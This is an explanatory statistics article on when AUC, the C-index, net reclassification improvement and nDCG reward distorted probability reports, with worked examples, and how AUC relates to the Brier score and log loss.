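Byrne's smallest counterexample has four cases and three possible outcomes. With probability 1/2, only cases 1 and 2 are positive. With probability 7/16, only case 3 is positive, and with probability 1/16, only case 4 is. An honest forecaster therefore reports 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16, which ties cases 1 and 2 at the top. The dishonest forecaster moves case 3 above them, for instance by reporting 0.6.

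| Positive cases | Probability | Positive-negative pairs | AUC of honest order | AUC with case 3 on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 only | 7/16 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 only | 1/16 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUC | | | 31/48 = 0.646 | 33/48 = 0.688 |

The false order has a higher expected AUC because AUC divides by the number of positive-negative pairs, which depends on the outcome. If cases 1 and 2 are positive, there are four pairs, so each counts for 1/4. If only case 3 is positive, there are three, so each counts for 1/3. Case 1 is more likely to be positive than case 3, but ranking case 1 above case 3 adds only 1/2 × 1/4 = 6/48 to expected AUC, while ranking case 3 above case 1 adds 7/16 × 1/3 = 7/48. The same is true of cases 2 and 3, so moving case 3 to the top raises expected AUC by 2/48 in total.

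In general, a forecaster can find the order with the highest expected AUC by dividing the probability of each possible outcome by its number of positive-negative pairs and rescaling the results to add up to one. The forecaster then ranks the cases by their probabilities of being positive under this new distribution instead of the true one. In the example, the outcome probabilities 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16 become 3/7, 1/2 and 1/14. Case 3 now has a 0.50 chance of being positive, while cases 1 and 2 have 0.43, so case 3 ranks above them.

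Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, had already derived this rule for a related problem, in which a model ranks the possible labels of a single item, such as the tags for a photograph. They score the ranking by the number of wrongly ordered pairs of labels, multiplied by a weight that may depend on which labels are correct. This weight is typically one divided by the number of pairs, as in AUC. They also show that fitting a separate logistic model for each label, with each training item given this weight, can produce the best ranking. These models learn the reweighted probabilities. Trained on many draws from Byrne's example, they would output about 0.43, 0.43, 0.50 and 0.07, so models can learn distorted probabilities even when nobody intends it.

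The Brier score gives no incentive to report false probabilities, even when the outcomes are dependent, because it divides by the number of cases, which is always four here. Reporting 0.6 instead of 7/16 for case 3 worsens the expected Brier score from 0.201 to 0.208.

Population AUC does not have this problem either, because it involves no changing number of pairs to divide by. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) notes that neither the population AUC nor the ranking that maximizes it depends on the prevalence. If the cases are independent draws, the expected empirical AUC also rises and falls with the population AUC. Byrne gives the exact relation for n cases with prevalence π, counting a set in which all the outcomes are the same as 1/2:

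E[empirical AUC] = (1 − u) × population AUC + u/2, where u = πⁿ + (1 − π)ⁿ

Here u is the chance that all the outcomes are the same. It can be large when positives are rare. With 100 cases and a prevalence of 1%, it is 37%. But it doesn't depend on the forecaster's scores, so the same way of scoring cases maximizes both kinds of AUC.

### An example with two candidate models

The four-case example is artificial because only three of the sixteen possible outcomes can happen. Byrne's second example is closer to practice. A forecaster ranks 100 cases, ten of which have some feature. The forecaster considers two models equally plausible, and the outcomes are independent under each model.

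| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being positive, ten cases with the feature | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| Chance of being positive, ninety cases without it | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.700 |

The honest order ranks the ninety cases without the feature first, because 0.700 is higher than 0.675. Its expected AUC is 0.496, which is worse than chance, while the reverse order's is 0.504. Reporting 0.7 for every case gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, so even that has a higher expected AUC than the honest order.

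If model A is right, the honest order ranks on average 90 more pairs correctly than incorrectly. If model B is right, it ranks 45 more incorrectly than correctly. Averaged over the two models, it still ranks more pairs correctly than incorrectly. But model A produces about 49 positives and 51 negatives, which make roughly 2,500 pairs, while model B produces about 90 positives and 10 negatives, which make roughly 860. Each pair therefore counts almost three times as much toward the AUC if model B is right. The honest order has an AUC of about 0.518 under model A and 0.474 under model B, so it falls further below 0.5 under B than it rises above 0.5 under A.

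This example is consistent with the theorem for independent draws. Whichever model is true, its order is the best one. But the forecaster has to choose an order without knowing which model is true, and AUC favors the order of the model with fewer pairs.

### When the incentive disappears

With two or three cases, the honest order is always optimal. Prati and Johari prove this by counting the pairs of one positive and one negative case. Two cases with different outcomes form one pair, and three cases that are not all alike always form two. The count can first vary with four cases, where two positives give four pairs, while one or three give three.

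For any number of cases from four up, a forecaster can sometimes raise expected AUC by reporting false probabilities. In Byrne's four-case example two of the honest probabilities are equal, so Prati and Johari construct another in which all four differ (8/11, 7/11, 6/11 and 5/11). Ranking the cases by these probabilities gives an expected AUC of 0.621, but swapping the middle two raises it to 0.629. To prove the result for larger sets, they add cases that are almost certain to be positive and put them at the top of both rankings. The gain never disappears completely, but with 100 cases their formula puts it at only about 0.0007. This construction doesn't show how large the gain can be in a large set.

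The incentive also disappears if everyone knows in advance how many cases will be positive, because the number of pairs is then fixed. Byrne mentions a Kaggle competition in which participants predicted which of 8,960 possible links in a social network existed. The organizers told them that exactly half did, so AUC was a proper way to score them. Knowing the number also changes what a forecaster believes. In the example with two models, a forecaster who hears that 90 of the 100 cases will be positive can be almost certain that model B is right, and will rank the ten cases with the feature highest.

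Suppose an unknown state of the world affects all the cases, but the outcomes are independent once we know that state. Byrne proves that AUC is still proper if the honest order is the same in every state. For example, a hospital may not know whether a flu season will be mild or severe, but if older patients are at greater risk either way, ranking them first maximizes the expected AUC. The example with two models violates this condition, because the cases with the feature are less likely than the others to be positive under model A and more likely under model B.

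Evaluators can also change the metric to the Mann–Whitney count, which is AUC before the division by the total number of pairs. Without the division, the advantage of ranking i above j is

P(i positive, j negative) − P(j positive, i negative) = pᵢ − pⱼ

This holds for any kind of dependence, because adding the probability that both are positive to each term turns them into pᵢ and pⱼ. The honest order therefore always maximizes the expected count. In the four-case example, it gets 39/16 pairs right on average, compared with 37/16 for the order with case 3 on top. Dembczyński and colleagues use the same identity and call it "remarkable", since it means a forecaster can ignore the dependence between outcomes. However, the count is hard to compare between datasets, because a set with more positive-negative pairs allows a higher count. Like AUC, the count depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't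 make forecasters report calibrated probabilities.

### Forecasts made one at a time

So far, the forecaster has had to submit all its reports before seeing any outcomes. If it instead learns each outcome before making the next report, and the evaluator calculates one AUC over all the reports at the end, it can get a perfect score even if it knows nothing about the next case. Byrne's strategy is to give each new case a higher probability than every known negative and a lower one than every known positive. Whatever the outcome, all the positives will still be above all the negatives, so the AUC is always 1 as long as both outcomes occur.

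One way to do this is to always report the midpoint of the remaining gap. The first report is 0.5. If that case is negative, the next report is 0.75, then 0.875 after a second negative. After ten negatives in a row, the forecaster reports 0.9995 for the eleventh case. If that case is positive, the AUC is 1, although the first ten reports were far too high. The Brier score for the eleven reports is 0.76, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who reports 0.5 each time.

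Switching to the Mann–Whitney count doesn't help, because this strategy ranks every pair correctly. The strategy works because later reports can use earlier outcomes, while AUC compares all the scores as if the forecaster had given them at the same time. Evaluators can prevent this by collecting all the reports in a batch before revealing any of its outcomes, and calculating a separate AUC for each batch. The Brier score and log loss don't need this precaution, since they compare each report only with its own outcome.

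### How much does this matter?

Byrne considers the dependence in both examples "quite extreme" and suspects that AUC may be proper under a weaker, more realistic condition than independence, such as a limit on the correlation between outcomes. Byrne leaves this open. Ten years later, Prati and Johari give no bound for mild dependence either.

The pairwise proof yields a rough bound. If the number of positive-negative pairs is at most r times as large in one possible outcome as in another, the value of a pair also varies by at most a factor of r. A forecaster can then gain from swapping cases i and j only if "i positive, j negative" is less than r times as likely as "j positive, i negative". If a forecaster is sure that between 90 and 110 of 1,000 cases will be positive, r is about 1.2, so swaps can raise expected AUC only between cases with nearly the same risk. But if the number of positives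 could be anywhere from 5 to 45, r is about 8.6, and swaps between cases with very different risks may raise expected AUC.

Rare events that come in waves are therefore the most worrying case. Card fraud may rise sharply when criminals obtain a new batch of stolen numbers, and harmful requests to an AI model may do the same when many people adopt the same way around its safeguards. Such waves could let a forecaster raise expected AUC by reporting probabilities that rank cases in a false order, but this is an inference, because both papers prove their results with constructed examples and neither measures how often real outcomes behave this way.

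An invented example shows how this could happen. A misuse filter, a classifier that flags harmful requests to an AI model, has to rank 1,000 requests. One hundred match a new attack pattern, another 100 show ordinary warning signs, and the other 800 show neither and are harmless. There is a 50% chance that a coordinated campaign is under way. If it is, 40 of the requests that match the pattern are harmful, and otherwise none of them are. Exactly five of the requests with ordinary warning signs are harmful in either case. The filter can't detect whether there is a campaign, so its honest probabilities of harm are 0.20 for each request that matches the pattern, 0.05 for each with ordinary warning signs, and 0 for the rest.

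| Order | AUC without a campaign | AUC with a campaign | Expected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: pattern first, then ordinary signs | 0.852 | 0.960 | 0.906 |
| False: ordinary signs first, then pattern | 0.952 | 0.878 | 0.915 |

The false order has the higher expected AUC, even though requests that match the pattern are four times as likely to be harmful. Without a campaign there are only five harmful requests, so each pair of a harmful and a harmless request counts 8.6 times as much as it does during a campaign. The higher AUC would be a poor guide for a team that can review only 100 requests. The team would find 20 harmful requests on average with the honest order (40 during a campaign and none otherwise) and five with the false order.

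In this example, two requests that match the pattern have a correlation of only about 0.24. If each of the three groups is ten times as large but the numbers of harmful requests stay the same, the correlation drops to about 0.02, yet the false order still raises expected AUC by about 0.01. A fixed limit on the correlation between pairs of cases can't guarantee that honest reporting is best, because even a weak correlation can make the total number of positives vary a lot if enough cases share it.

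The example also works only if the order of risk changes between the two situations. If ten of the requests that match the pattern were harmful even without a campaign, the matching requests would be riskier than those with ordinary warning signs in both situations, and the honest order would have the highest expected AUC. The forecaster has no reason to misreport if a wave makes every request riskier but leaves the order the same.

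The way an evaluator combines results from different periods can create or remove this incentive. Suppose the evaluator has data from two periods, one with a campaign and one without. If it calculates an AUC for each period and averages them, the false order scores higher, 0.915 to 0.906, as in the table. If it pools all 2,000 requests and calculates a single AUC, the honest order scores higher, 0.941 to 0.879, because every pair then counts the same.

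## Which other ranking metrics can reward distorted outputs?

Under AUC, forecasters have no reason to misreport their probabilities as long as the outcomes are independent. Two metrics used in medicine can reward false probabilities even when patients' outcomes are independent. These are the concordance index, the usual metric for survival models, and net reclassification improvement, which researchers use to decide whether a new test adds anything to an existing risk model. DCG and nDCG, which evaluate ranked lists such as search results, are more like AUC in this respect.

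### The concordance index

As a formula, the C-index is

C = P(risk of i > risk of j, given that i has the event before j)

Doctors often want to know something else, such as the chance that a patient will die within five years. The time-dependent AUC for a date t treats everyone who has had the event by then as positive and everyone else as negative:

AUC_t = P(risk of i > risk of j, given that i has the event by t and j does not)

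Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, show that true risks always maximize AUC_t but not always the C-index. The C-index measures how well predictions match the order of events, while a five-year risk concerns only whether the event happens within five years.

A small example shows the difference. Patients of type A have a 50% chance of dying within a year, always in month 1. Patients of type B have a 60% chance, always in month 11. All outcomes are independent. For a pair with one patient of each type, there are four possibilities:

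| Outcome | Probability | Who dies first | Counts for one-year AUC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both die | 0.30 | A | no |
| Only A dies | 0.20 | A | yes |
| Only B dies | 0.30 | B | yes |
| Neither dies | 0.20 | – | no |

The honest one-year risks rank B above A. This order is correct in 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5% of the pairs that count for the C-index, and the reverse order is correct in the other 62.5%. For the one-year AUC, the honest order is correct in 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% of pairs and the reverse order in 40%. Pairs of the same type are tied under either order. A forecaster judged by the C-index therefore scores higher by reporting a higher one-year risk for type A.

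In Blanche and colleagues' own, more extreme example, everyone has the same 63% risk of the event within one year, and a marker affects only the timing. For some marker values many events come early, and for others they cluster around the one-year mark. The true one-year risks are all tied, so their C-index is 0.5. A Cox model, the standard regression for survival data, can rank people by the marker and get a C-index of 0.619, although it is wrong about their one-year risks. Ending the follow-up at one year makes the problem worse, raising the model's C-index to 0.679. The one-year AUC is 0.5 for both the true risks and the model's predictions.

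The C-index can reward distorted risks when patients' hazards cross, meaning that their order changes over time. A patient's hazard at a given moment is the rate at which the event happens to people like them who have not yet had it. Blanche and colleagues prove that the true risks maximize the C-index if the order of the patients' hazards is the same at every moment. This condition holds if a Cox model with constant effects is true, because the ratio between any two patients' hazards then stays the same. It fails when, for example, surgery raises a patient's hazard above that of other patients at first but lowers it below theirs later. Choosing a Cox model doesn't solve the problem, because the patients' actual hazards must meet the condition.

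AUC_t and the C-index can differ a lot on real data. For a model that predicts the recurrence of kidney cancer, the five-year AUC was 0.813 and the C-index over the whole follow-up was 0.672. The two numbers are not interchangeable, though this gap doesn't show that the C-index picked a wrong model. *Efficient nonparametric estimators of discrimination measures with censored survival data* (Breum and Martinussen, 2025) repeats the advice to use AUC_t for risks by a fixed date, and gives a way to estimate it without a correct model of which patients leave the study early.

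Letting each patient's risk score change over time can also repair the C-index. Gandy and Matcham (2023), in *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*, compare two patients' scores at the moment the first of them has the event. They prove that the true model gets the best possible C-index if and only if the scores rank patients by their hazards at that moment. The simplest such score is the hazard itself.

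They tested this on 100 simulated datasets of 2,000 people in two groups. Group 0 has a constant hazard of 0.5, while group 1's hazard equals the time t, so the hazards cross at t = 0.5. Observation ends at t = 1.1. They compared the true model with three wrong ones. The first multiplies group 1's hazard by ten after t = 0.5, the second halves group 0's hazard, and the third halves group 1's. The table gives each model's average C-index and the number of datasets in which the true model came first or tied for first.

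| Risk score used in the C-index | True model | Group 1 × 10 | Group 0 halved | Group 1 halved | True model first or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at the first event | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 98 |
| Predicted risk up to the first event | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Predicted risk up to t = 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 4 |
| Predicted median survival time | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 4 |

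The variant in the second row, which is common in deep learning, never selected the true model. In the third row, a model that ranks the two groups in the wrong order scores higher than the true model because events in group 0 tend to come earlier. By t = 1.05, the true risk is 42% in group 1 and 41% in group 0, but the false model halves group 1's hazard, which puts that group's risk at 24%. Even the proper version in the first row gives the same score to the true model and one that makes group 1's hazard ten times too high, because both rank the hazards in the same order. Gandy and Matcham chose the hazards to show that such errors are possible, and say further studies would be needed to learn how typical they are.

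Because the C-index has so many variants, researchers can pick the one that suits them. *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* (Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer, 2022) compares a Cox model with a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, after training both on two thirds of a dataset about rats and testing them on the rest. With the variant that compares predicted risks up to the first event, the Cox model scored 0.852 and the forest 0.757. Adding up each animal's predicted cumulative hazard over time instead put the forest ahead, at 0.878 to 0.859. Judging the forest at its most favourable time point raised its C-index to 0.897.

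Sonabend and colleagues recommend the summed cumulative hazard because it works for any model that predicts a full survival curve. But it gives each patient one fixed score, so by Gandy and Matcham's theorem it cannot be proper when hazards cross. Sonabend and colleagues also advise choosing a variant before the experiment and naming it in the paper, which prevents cherry-picking but doesn't make the variant proper.

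### Net reclassification improvement

Net reclassification improvement (NRI, also called the net reclassification index) compares a new risk model with an old one, person by person. A good new model should raise the risks of people who go on to have the event and lower those of people who don't. As Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, define it,

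NRI = P(up | event) − P(down | event) + P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)

The net reclassification improvement (NRI) has a maximum of 2. Its category-free version counts any change in a person's risk, however small, as a move up or down. The index dates from 2008, and by 2013 about 800 papers had cited the original article and used the term. NRI compares each person's new risk with their own old risk rather than with other people's, so it is not strictly a ranking metric. But like AUC, it counts only the direction of a difference, not its size.

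This makes the NRI easy to exploit. *Net Reclassification Index*, a 2015 blog post by the statistician Thomas Lumley, gives the simplest case, in which the old model is correct and the new one pushes high risks higher and low risks lower. Take the thirty cases from the first section, with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and suppose the new model reports 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. Nine of the fifteen positives move up and one moves down, while nine of the fifteen negatives move down and one moves up. The NRI is 8/15 + 8/15 = 1.07, which looks like a huge improvement. The AUC stays at 0.856, but the Brier score worsens from 0.143 to 0.149 and log loss from 0.448 to 0.544. The NRI would be the same if the new model reported 0.901, 0.5 and 0.099.

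The incentive is easy to derive. Let q be a person's true risk and π the prevalence, and let s be +1 if the new model raises that person's risk, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it leaves it alone. In a large sample of n people, the person adds on average

(s / n) × [q/π − (1 − q)/(1 − π)] = (s / n) × (q − π) / (π(1 − π))

A forecaster maximizes expected NRI by raising the predicted risk of everyone whose true risk is above the prevalence and lowering everyone else's, whether or not the old predictions were right. If the old model predicts 0.95 for someone whose true risk is 0.9, correcting the error lowers the expected NRI whenever the prevalence is below 0.9. This holds even when outcomes are independent.

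Jørgen Hilden and Thomas Gerds showed in 2013 that miscalibration can improve the net reclassification index (NRI), which they attributed to NRI not being a proper scoring rule, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017). In one of their examples, Hilden and Gerds grew a "greedy" and a "modest" regression tree on the same training data. The greedy tree was more prone to overfitting, or treating chance patterns as real, which usually makes predicted risks too extreme. On new data, the greedy tree did better on NRI even though the modest tree had the better Brier score. *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (Pepe, Fang and colleagues, 2013) added a theoretical example in which a miscalibrated model that includes a useless marker provably gets a positive NRI.

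Researchers can run into this problem without trying to cheat. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, used a simulated cohort of 10,000 people. They fitted the models to 419 of them and tested on the other 9,581, adding either one useful marker or four markers of pure noise to a baseline risk score.

| Added to the baseline model | Change in AUC | Category-free NRI | Two-category NRI |
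|---|---|---|---|
| One useful marker | +0.034 | 0.690 | 0.065 |
| Four useless markers | −0.012 | 0.129 | 0.023 |

The useless markers made the predictions worse, and AUC correctly fell, but both versions of NRI were positive and statistically significant. In 100 repetitions with new random splits, the category-free NRI falsely showed a significant improvement 62 times and the two-category NRI 82 times, while the change in AUC never did.

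Lumley explains why noise tends to move risks in the rewarded direction. Logistic regression keeps the average risk about right, even when it includes a useless marker. A low risk has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise, so a few large increases balance many small decreases, and most low-risk people move down. The reverse holds for high risks, so most high-risk people move up. Since events are more common among high-risk people, the NRI is positive. In a linear model, which lacks this asymmetry, the NRI of a useless marker averaged close to zero. Even that is too high, because the noise makes the predictions slightly worse.

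The two-category version counts only moves across one threshold, so it equals the change in TPR minus the change in FPR, as Kerr and colleagues point out. By the formula above, a model scores best on this metric when it reports a risk above the threshold for everyone whose true risk exceeds the prevalence. If the prevalence is 3.6% and the threshold is 10%, a model gains by reporting more than 10% for someone whose true risk is 6%.

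Those are the prevalence and threshold in a heart disease study that Kerr and colleagues reanalysed, in which the new model added a measure of coronary artery calcium. The NRI was +0.164, the sum of +0.191 for people who had a coronary event and −0.027 for those who didn't. Because the second group was far larger, the new model moved more people to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side. It may still have been worth using if missing an event is much worse than a false alarm, but the NRI doesn't show whether it was. Kerr and colleagues advise reporting the two parts separately.

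### DCG and nDCG

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is higher when relevant items are near the top of a ranked list. A relevant item in position r adds w(r) = 1/log₂(r + 1) to the score, which is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. Irrelevant items add nothing. Normalized DCG (nDCG) divides the total by the highest DCG possible for that list, so a perfect ranking always scores 1. The highest possible DCG is 1 if one item is relevant and 1.63 if two are.

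The raw sum is proper for the ranking, as Prati and Johari prove. If pⱼ is the probability that item j is relevant, then

expected DCG = Σ pⱼ × w(position of j)

The expected score is largest when the items with the highest probabilities get the highest weights, so the honest order is always optimal. This holds even if the items' relevance is dependent, because the formula uses only each item's own probability. The same proof covers precision among the top k, which gives equal weight to the first k positions and none to the rest.

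The proof fails with normalization because the divisor depends on how many items turn out to be relevant. Prati and Johari give an example with three items. There is a 0.45 probability that only item 1 is relevant, a 0.54 probability that items 2 and 3 are, and a 0.01 probability that only item 2 is. The items' true probabilities of being relevant are therefore 0.45, 0.55 and 0.54, and ranking by them gives the order 2, 3, 1.

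| Order | Expected DCG | Expected nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 2, 3, 1 | 1.116 | 0.775 |
| False: 1, 2, 3 | 1.067 | 0.831 |

This is the same mechanism as in Byrne's four-case example for AUC. When item 1 is relevant, it is the only relevant item, so nDCG divides its DCG by 1. Items 2 and 3 are usually relevant together, in which case nDCG divides their DCG by 1.63. After this division, item 1 is worth 0.45, item 2 about 0.34 and item 3 about 0.33, so the best order for nDCG is 1, 2, 3.

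The conditions that protect AUC also protect nDCG. If the number of relevant items is known in advance, the divisor is fixed and nDCG behaves like DCG. If each item's relevance is independent of the others', the pairwise proof for AUC carries over. The order of two items matters only when exactly one of them is relevant, and the divisor then depends only on the other items. But independence is often unrealistic for search results. If someone searches for "jaguar", the pages about cars are likely to be either all relevant or all irrelevant.

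The way a metric treats ties can also reward distorted outputs. Some definitions give tied items the best position among them, so a forecaster who reports the same number for every item puts them all in first place. If two items have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, ranking them in the correct order gives an expected DCG of 0.889, while tying them gives 1. Evaluators can prevent this by breaking ties before computing positions.

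### AUC pooled over groups or classes

As in the earlier example of two clinics, recalibrating each group separately can raise the pooled AUC. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores can also greatly raise or lower the pooled AUC without changing the AUC within any group.

Suppose a specialist clinic and a general practice each give the same test to twenty patients, and in each place ten get a high result and ten get a low one. At the clinic, nine of the patients with a high result are ill, as are seven of those with a low result. At the practice, three with a high result are ill, as is one with a low result. The table shows four ways to turn this information into reports.

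| | Clinic: high, low | Practice: high, low | AUC within each place | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.656 | 0.850 |
| Test result only | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.656 | 0.600 |
| Places swapped | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.656 | 0.250 |
| Place only | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.800 |

The first three rows differ only in a constant added to each place's reports, yet the pooled AUC ranges from 0.25 to 0.85. The honest reports score highest, consistent with the theorem for independent cases, so a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has no incentive to shift them under the pooled AUC.

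The pooled AUC can still lead to a bad choice between imperfect models. It is higher for the forecaster who knows only the place (0.800) than for the one who knows only the test result (0.600). The first forecaster is useless when each place has to decide which of its own patients to treat first, but is the better guide when one hospital has to choose ten patients from all forty. Ten patients drawn at random from the clinic include eight who are ill on average, compared with six for ten drawn from those with a high test result.

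Averaging the AUCs within each population ignores how risks compare between populations. The average is 0.656 for the honest reports and also for the swapped ones, which give the healthier population the higher risks. An evaluator needs both this average and the pooled AUC to see whether a model's advantage comes from telling the populations apart or from telling patients apart within a population.

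The same issue arises when a model assigns several labels to each item, such as tags to a photograph, and the evaluator combines the labels' AUCs. "Micro-AUC" can refer to two different statistics. Prati and Johari use it for the average of the labels' separate AUCs, weighted by the number of positives for each label. The micro option in the software library scikit-learn instead pools all the scores and computes a single AUC. The two can differ when scores for different labels are not on a common scale, which Prati and Johari describe as typical when each label has its own model. In their example with four items and three labels, the separate AUCs are 0.5, 1 and 0.67. The weighted average is 0.78, while pooling the same scores gives 0.60.

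### The metrics compared

In the table below, "rescaling" means applying the same strictly increasing function to all the scores, and "proper for the ranking" means that ranking by the true probabilities maximizes the metric's expected value. The entries for DCG and nDCG assume that the evaluator breaks ties.

| Metric | Ignores rescaling? | Proper for the ranking? | When can distortion strictly raise it? |
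|---|---|---|---|
| Population AUC | yes | yes | never |
| Empirical AUC | yes | if outcomes are independent or the number of positives is known | for some kinds of dependence between outcomes |
| C-index, for risk by a fixed date | yes | if the order of the hazards never changes | when hazards cross, even if patients are independent |
| C-index with the hazard as the score | yes | yes, for ranking hazards | never, in the population |
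| Time-dependent AUC | yes | yes | never, in the population |
| Category-free NRI | no | no | when the new model moves correct risks further from the prevalence |
| Two-category NRI | no | no | when true risks lie between the prevalence and the threshold |
| DCG, precision among the top k | yes | yes, for any dependence | never |
| nDCG | yes | if relevance is independent or the number of relevant items is known | for some kinds of dependence between items |
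| Pooled AUC | yes, but not separate shifts for each group | as for AUC | as for AUC |
| Average of within-group AUCs | yes, including separate shifts for each group | within each group, as for AUC | as for AUC, within a group |

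## How is AUC related mathematically to the Brier score and log loss?

AUC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, and the Brier score is the average squared error. Both can be rewritten algebraically as the average loss from decisions based on a classifier's output. They differ in how the decision-maker sets the threshold and in how much weight each possible loss from an error gets.

### The Brier score as an average cost

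Suppose a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so nothing is lost by making them add up to 1. At c = 0.1, for example, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a case has probability q of being positive, flagging it costs (1 − q)c on average and leaving it alone costs q(1 − c). Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − q)c < q(1 − c), which simplifies to q > c

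The best rule is therefore to flag every case whose probability exceeds c. A doctor who trusts the reported probability p flags a case when p > c.

Now suppose the evaluator doesn't know c and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A positive case costs 1 − c whenever c is above p, because the doctor misses it. A negative case costs c whenever c is below p. Twice the average cost is

positive case: 2 × ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

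negative case: 2 × ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²

These are the squared errors, so the Brier score is twice the average cost of acting on the stated probabilities. The honest forecaster in the example of thirty cases, who reports 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the three groups, gets its score of 0.143 as follows:

| Cost of a false alarm, c | Groups flagged | False alarms | Misses | Contribution to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
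| 0 to 0.1 | all | 15 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | top and middle | 6 | 1 | 0.0667 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | top | 1 | 6 | 0.0667 |
| 0.9 to 1 | none | 0 | 15 | 0.0050 |

By the same calculation, the forecaster who divides these reports by ten has a Brier score of 0.432, of which 0.414 comes from values of c above 0.09, where the doctor flags nobody.

### Log loss weights the costs differently

Other proper scoring rules average the same costs with different weights. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome has the form

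score = ∫₀¹ w(c) × (cost at c) dc

where the weights w(c) are never negative. The rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive at practically every c. The misclassification rate puts all its weight on c = 0.5, which is why it is only semi-proper. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the weights for the two best-known rules, which are constant for the Brier score and proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)) for log loss. With the costs as defined here, the constant is 2 and the weight for log loss is exactly 1/(c(1 − c)). For a positive case, the factor 1 − c cancels and leaves ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p, as it should.

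The log loss weight is 4 at c = 0.5, about 11 at c = 0.1 and about 101 at c = 0.01. Log loss therefore puts much more weight than the Brier score on decisions in which one kind of error is far worse than the other. The weight grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, which is why log loss can be infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to the implied judgment that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously." Whether that is a fault depends on the use. The difference between 0.01% and 1% hardly matters to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it matters a lot to someone screening for a rare and deadly disease.

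Plotting twice the average cost against c gives a Murphy curve, and the area under it is the Brier score. A forecaster whose curve is lower than another's at every c is better under every proper scoring rule. For the solar flare forecasts, the curves of Trinity College Dublin and the Korean agency cross. Trinity has the lower cost for c up to about 0.3 and the Korean agency for c above 0.5, so which one ranks higher depends on the scoring rule.

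Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasters cross as often as their ROC curves do. If one calibrated forecaster's ROC curve lies entirely above the other's, that forecaster has both the higher AUC and the better score under every proper rule. AUC and the Brier score can therefore rank two calibrated forecasters differently only if their ROC curves cross.

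### Hand's objection to AUC

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that AUC is seriously flawed as a measure of how well a classifier supports decisions. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) sets out this argument step by step before replying to it.

Hand assumes that for each c the decision-maker uses the best possible threshold, which is the score at which the true probability of being positive equals c. This makes the stated probabilities irrelevant, since only the order of the cases and their actual risks count. The remaining question is how to weight the values of c. If the weights follow the distribution of the true probabilities at the classifier's scores, then

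twice the average cost = 4π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

where π is the prevalence. To see why, note that choosing c in this way amounts to picking a case at random and using its score as the threshold. If its probability is c, the case is positive with probability c and negative with probability 1 − c. The two costs, c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, therefore act as the chances that the threshold case is positive or negative. A false alarm then corresponds to a negative case that scores above a random positive one, and a miss to a positive case that scores below a random negative one. Both are wrongly ordered pairs, and AUC is the share of pairs that are not.

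Half of the thirty cases are positive, so 4π(1 − π) is 1 and the formula gives 1 − AUC. The honest forecaster and the coarser rival, who reports 0.7 for the top two groups and 0.1 for the bottom one, compare as follows:

| Forecaster | Values of c that count | Weights | Twice the average cost | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1/3 each | 0.144 | 0.856 |
| Coarser rival | 0.7, 0.1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.233 | 0.767 |

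Hand objects to the second and third columns. The value of c measures how bad it is to treat a healthy patient compared with leaving a sick one untreated. It depends on the disease and the treatment, not on which software the hospital uses. Yet AUC, read as an average cost, evaluates one forecaster at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the other at 0.7 and 0.1. Hand likened this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres.

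Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The original version weights the costs by 6c(1 − c), the density of the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is highest at c = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. It rescales the average cost so that H is 0 for a classifier with no information and 1 for a perfect one. In the example, H is 0.46 for the honest forecaster and 0.35 for the rival. It is also 0.46 for the forecaster who divides the honest reports by ten, because H uses the best threshold for each cost and so, like AUC, does not measure miscalibration.

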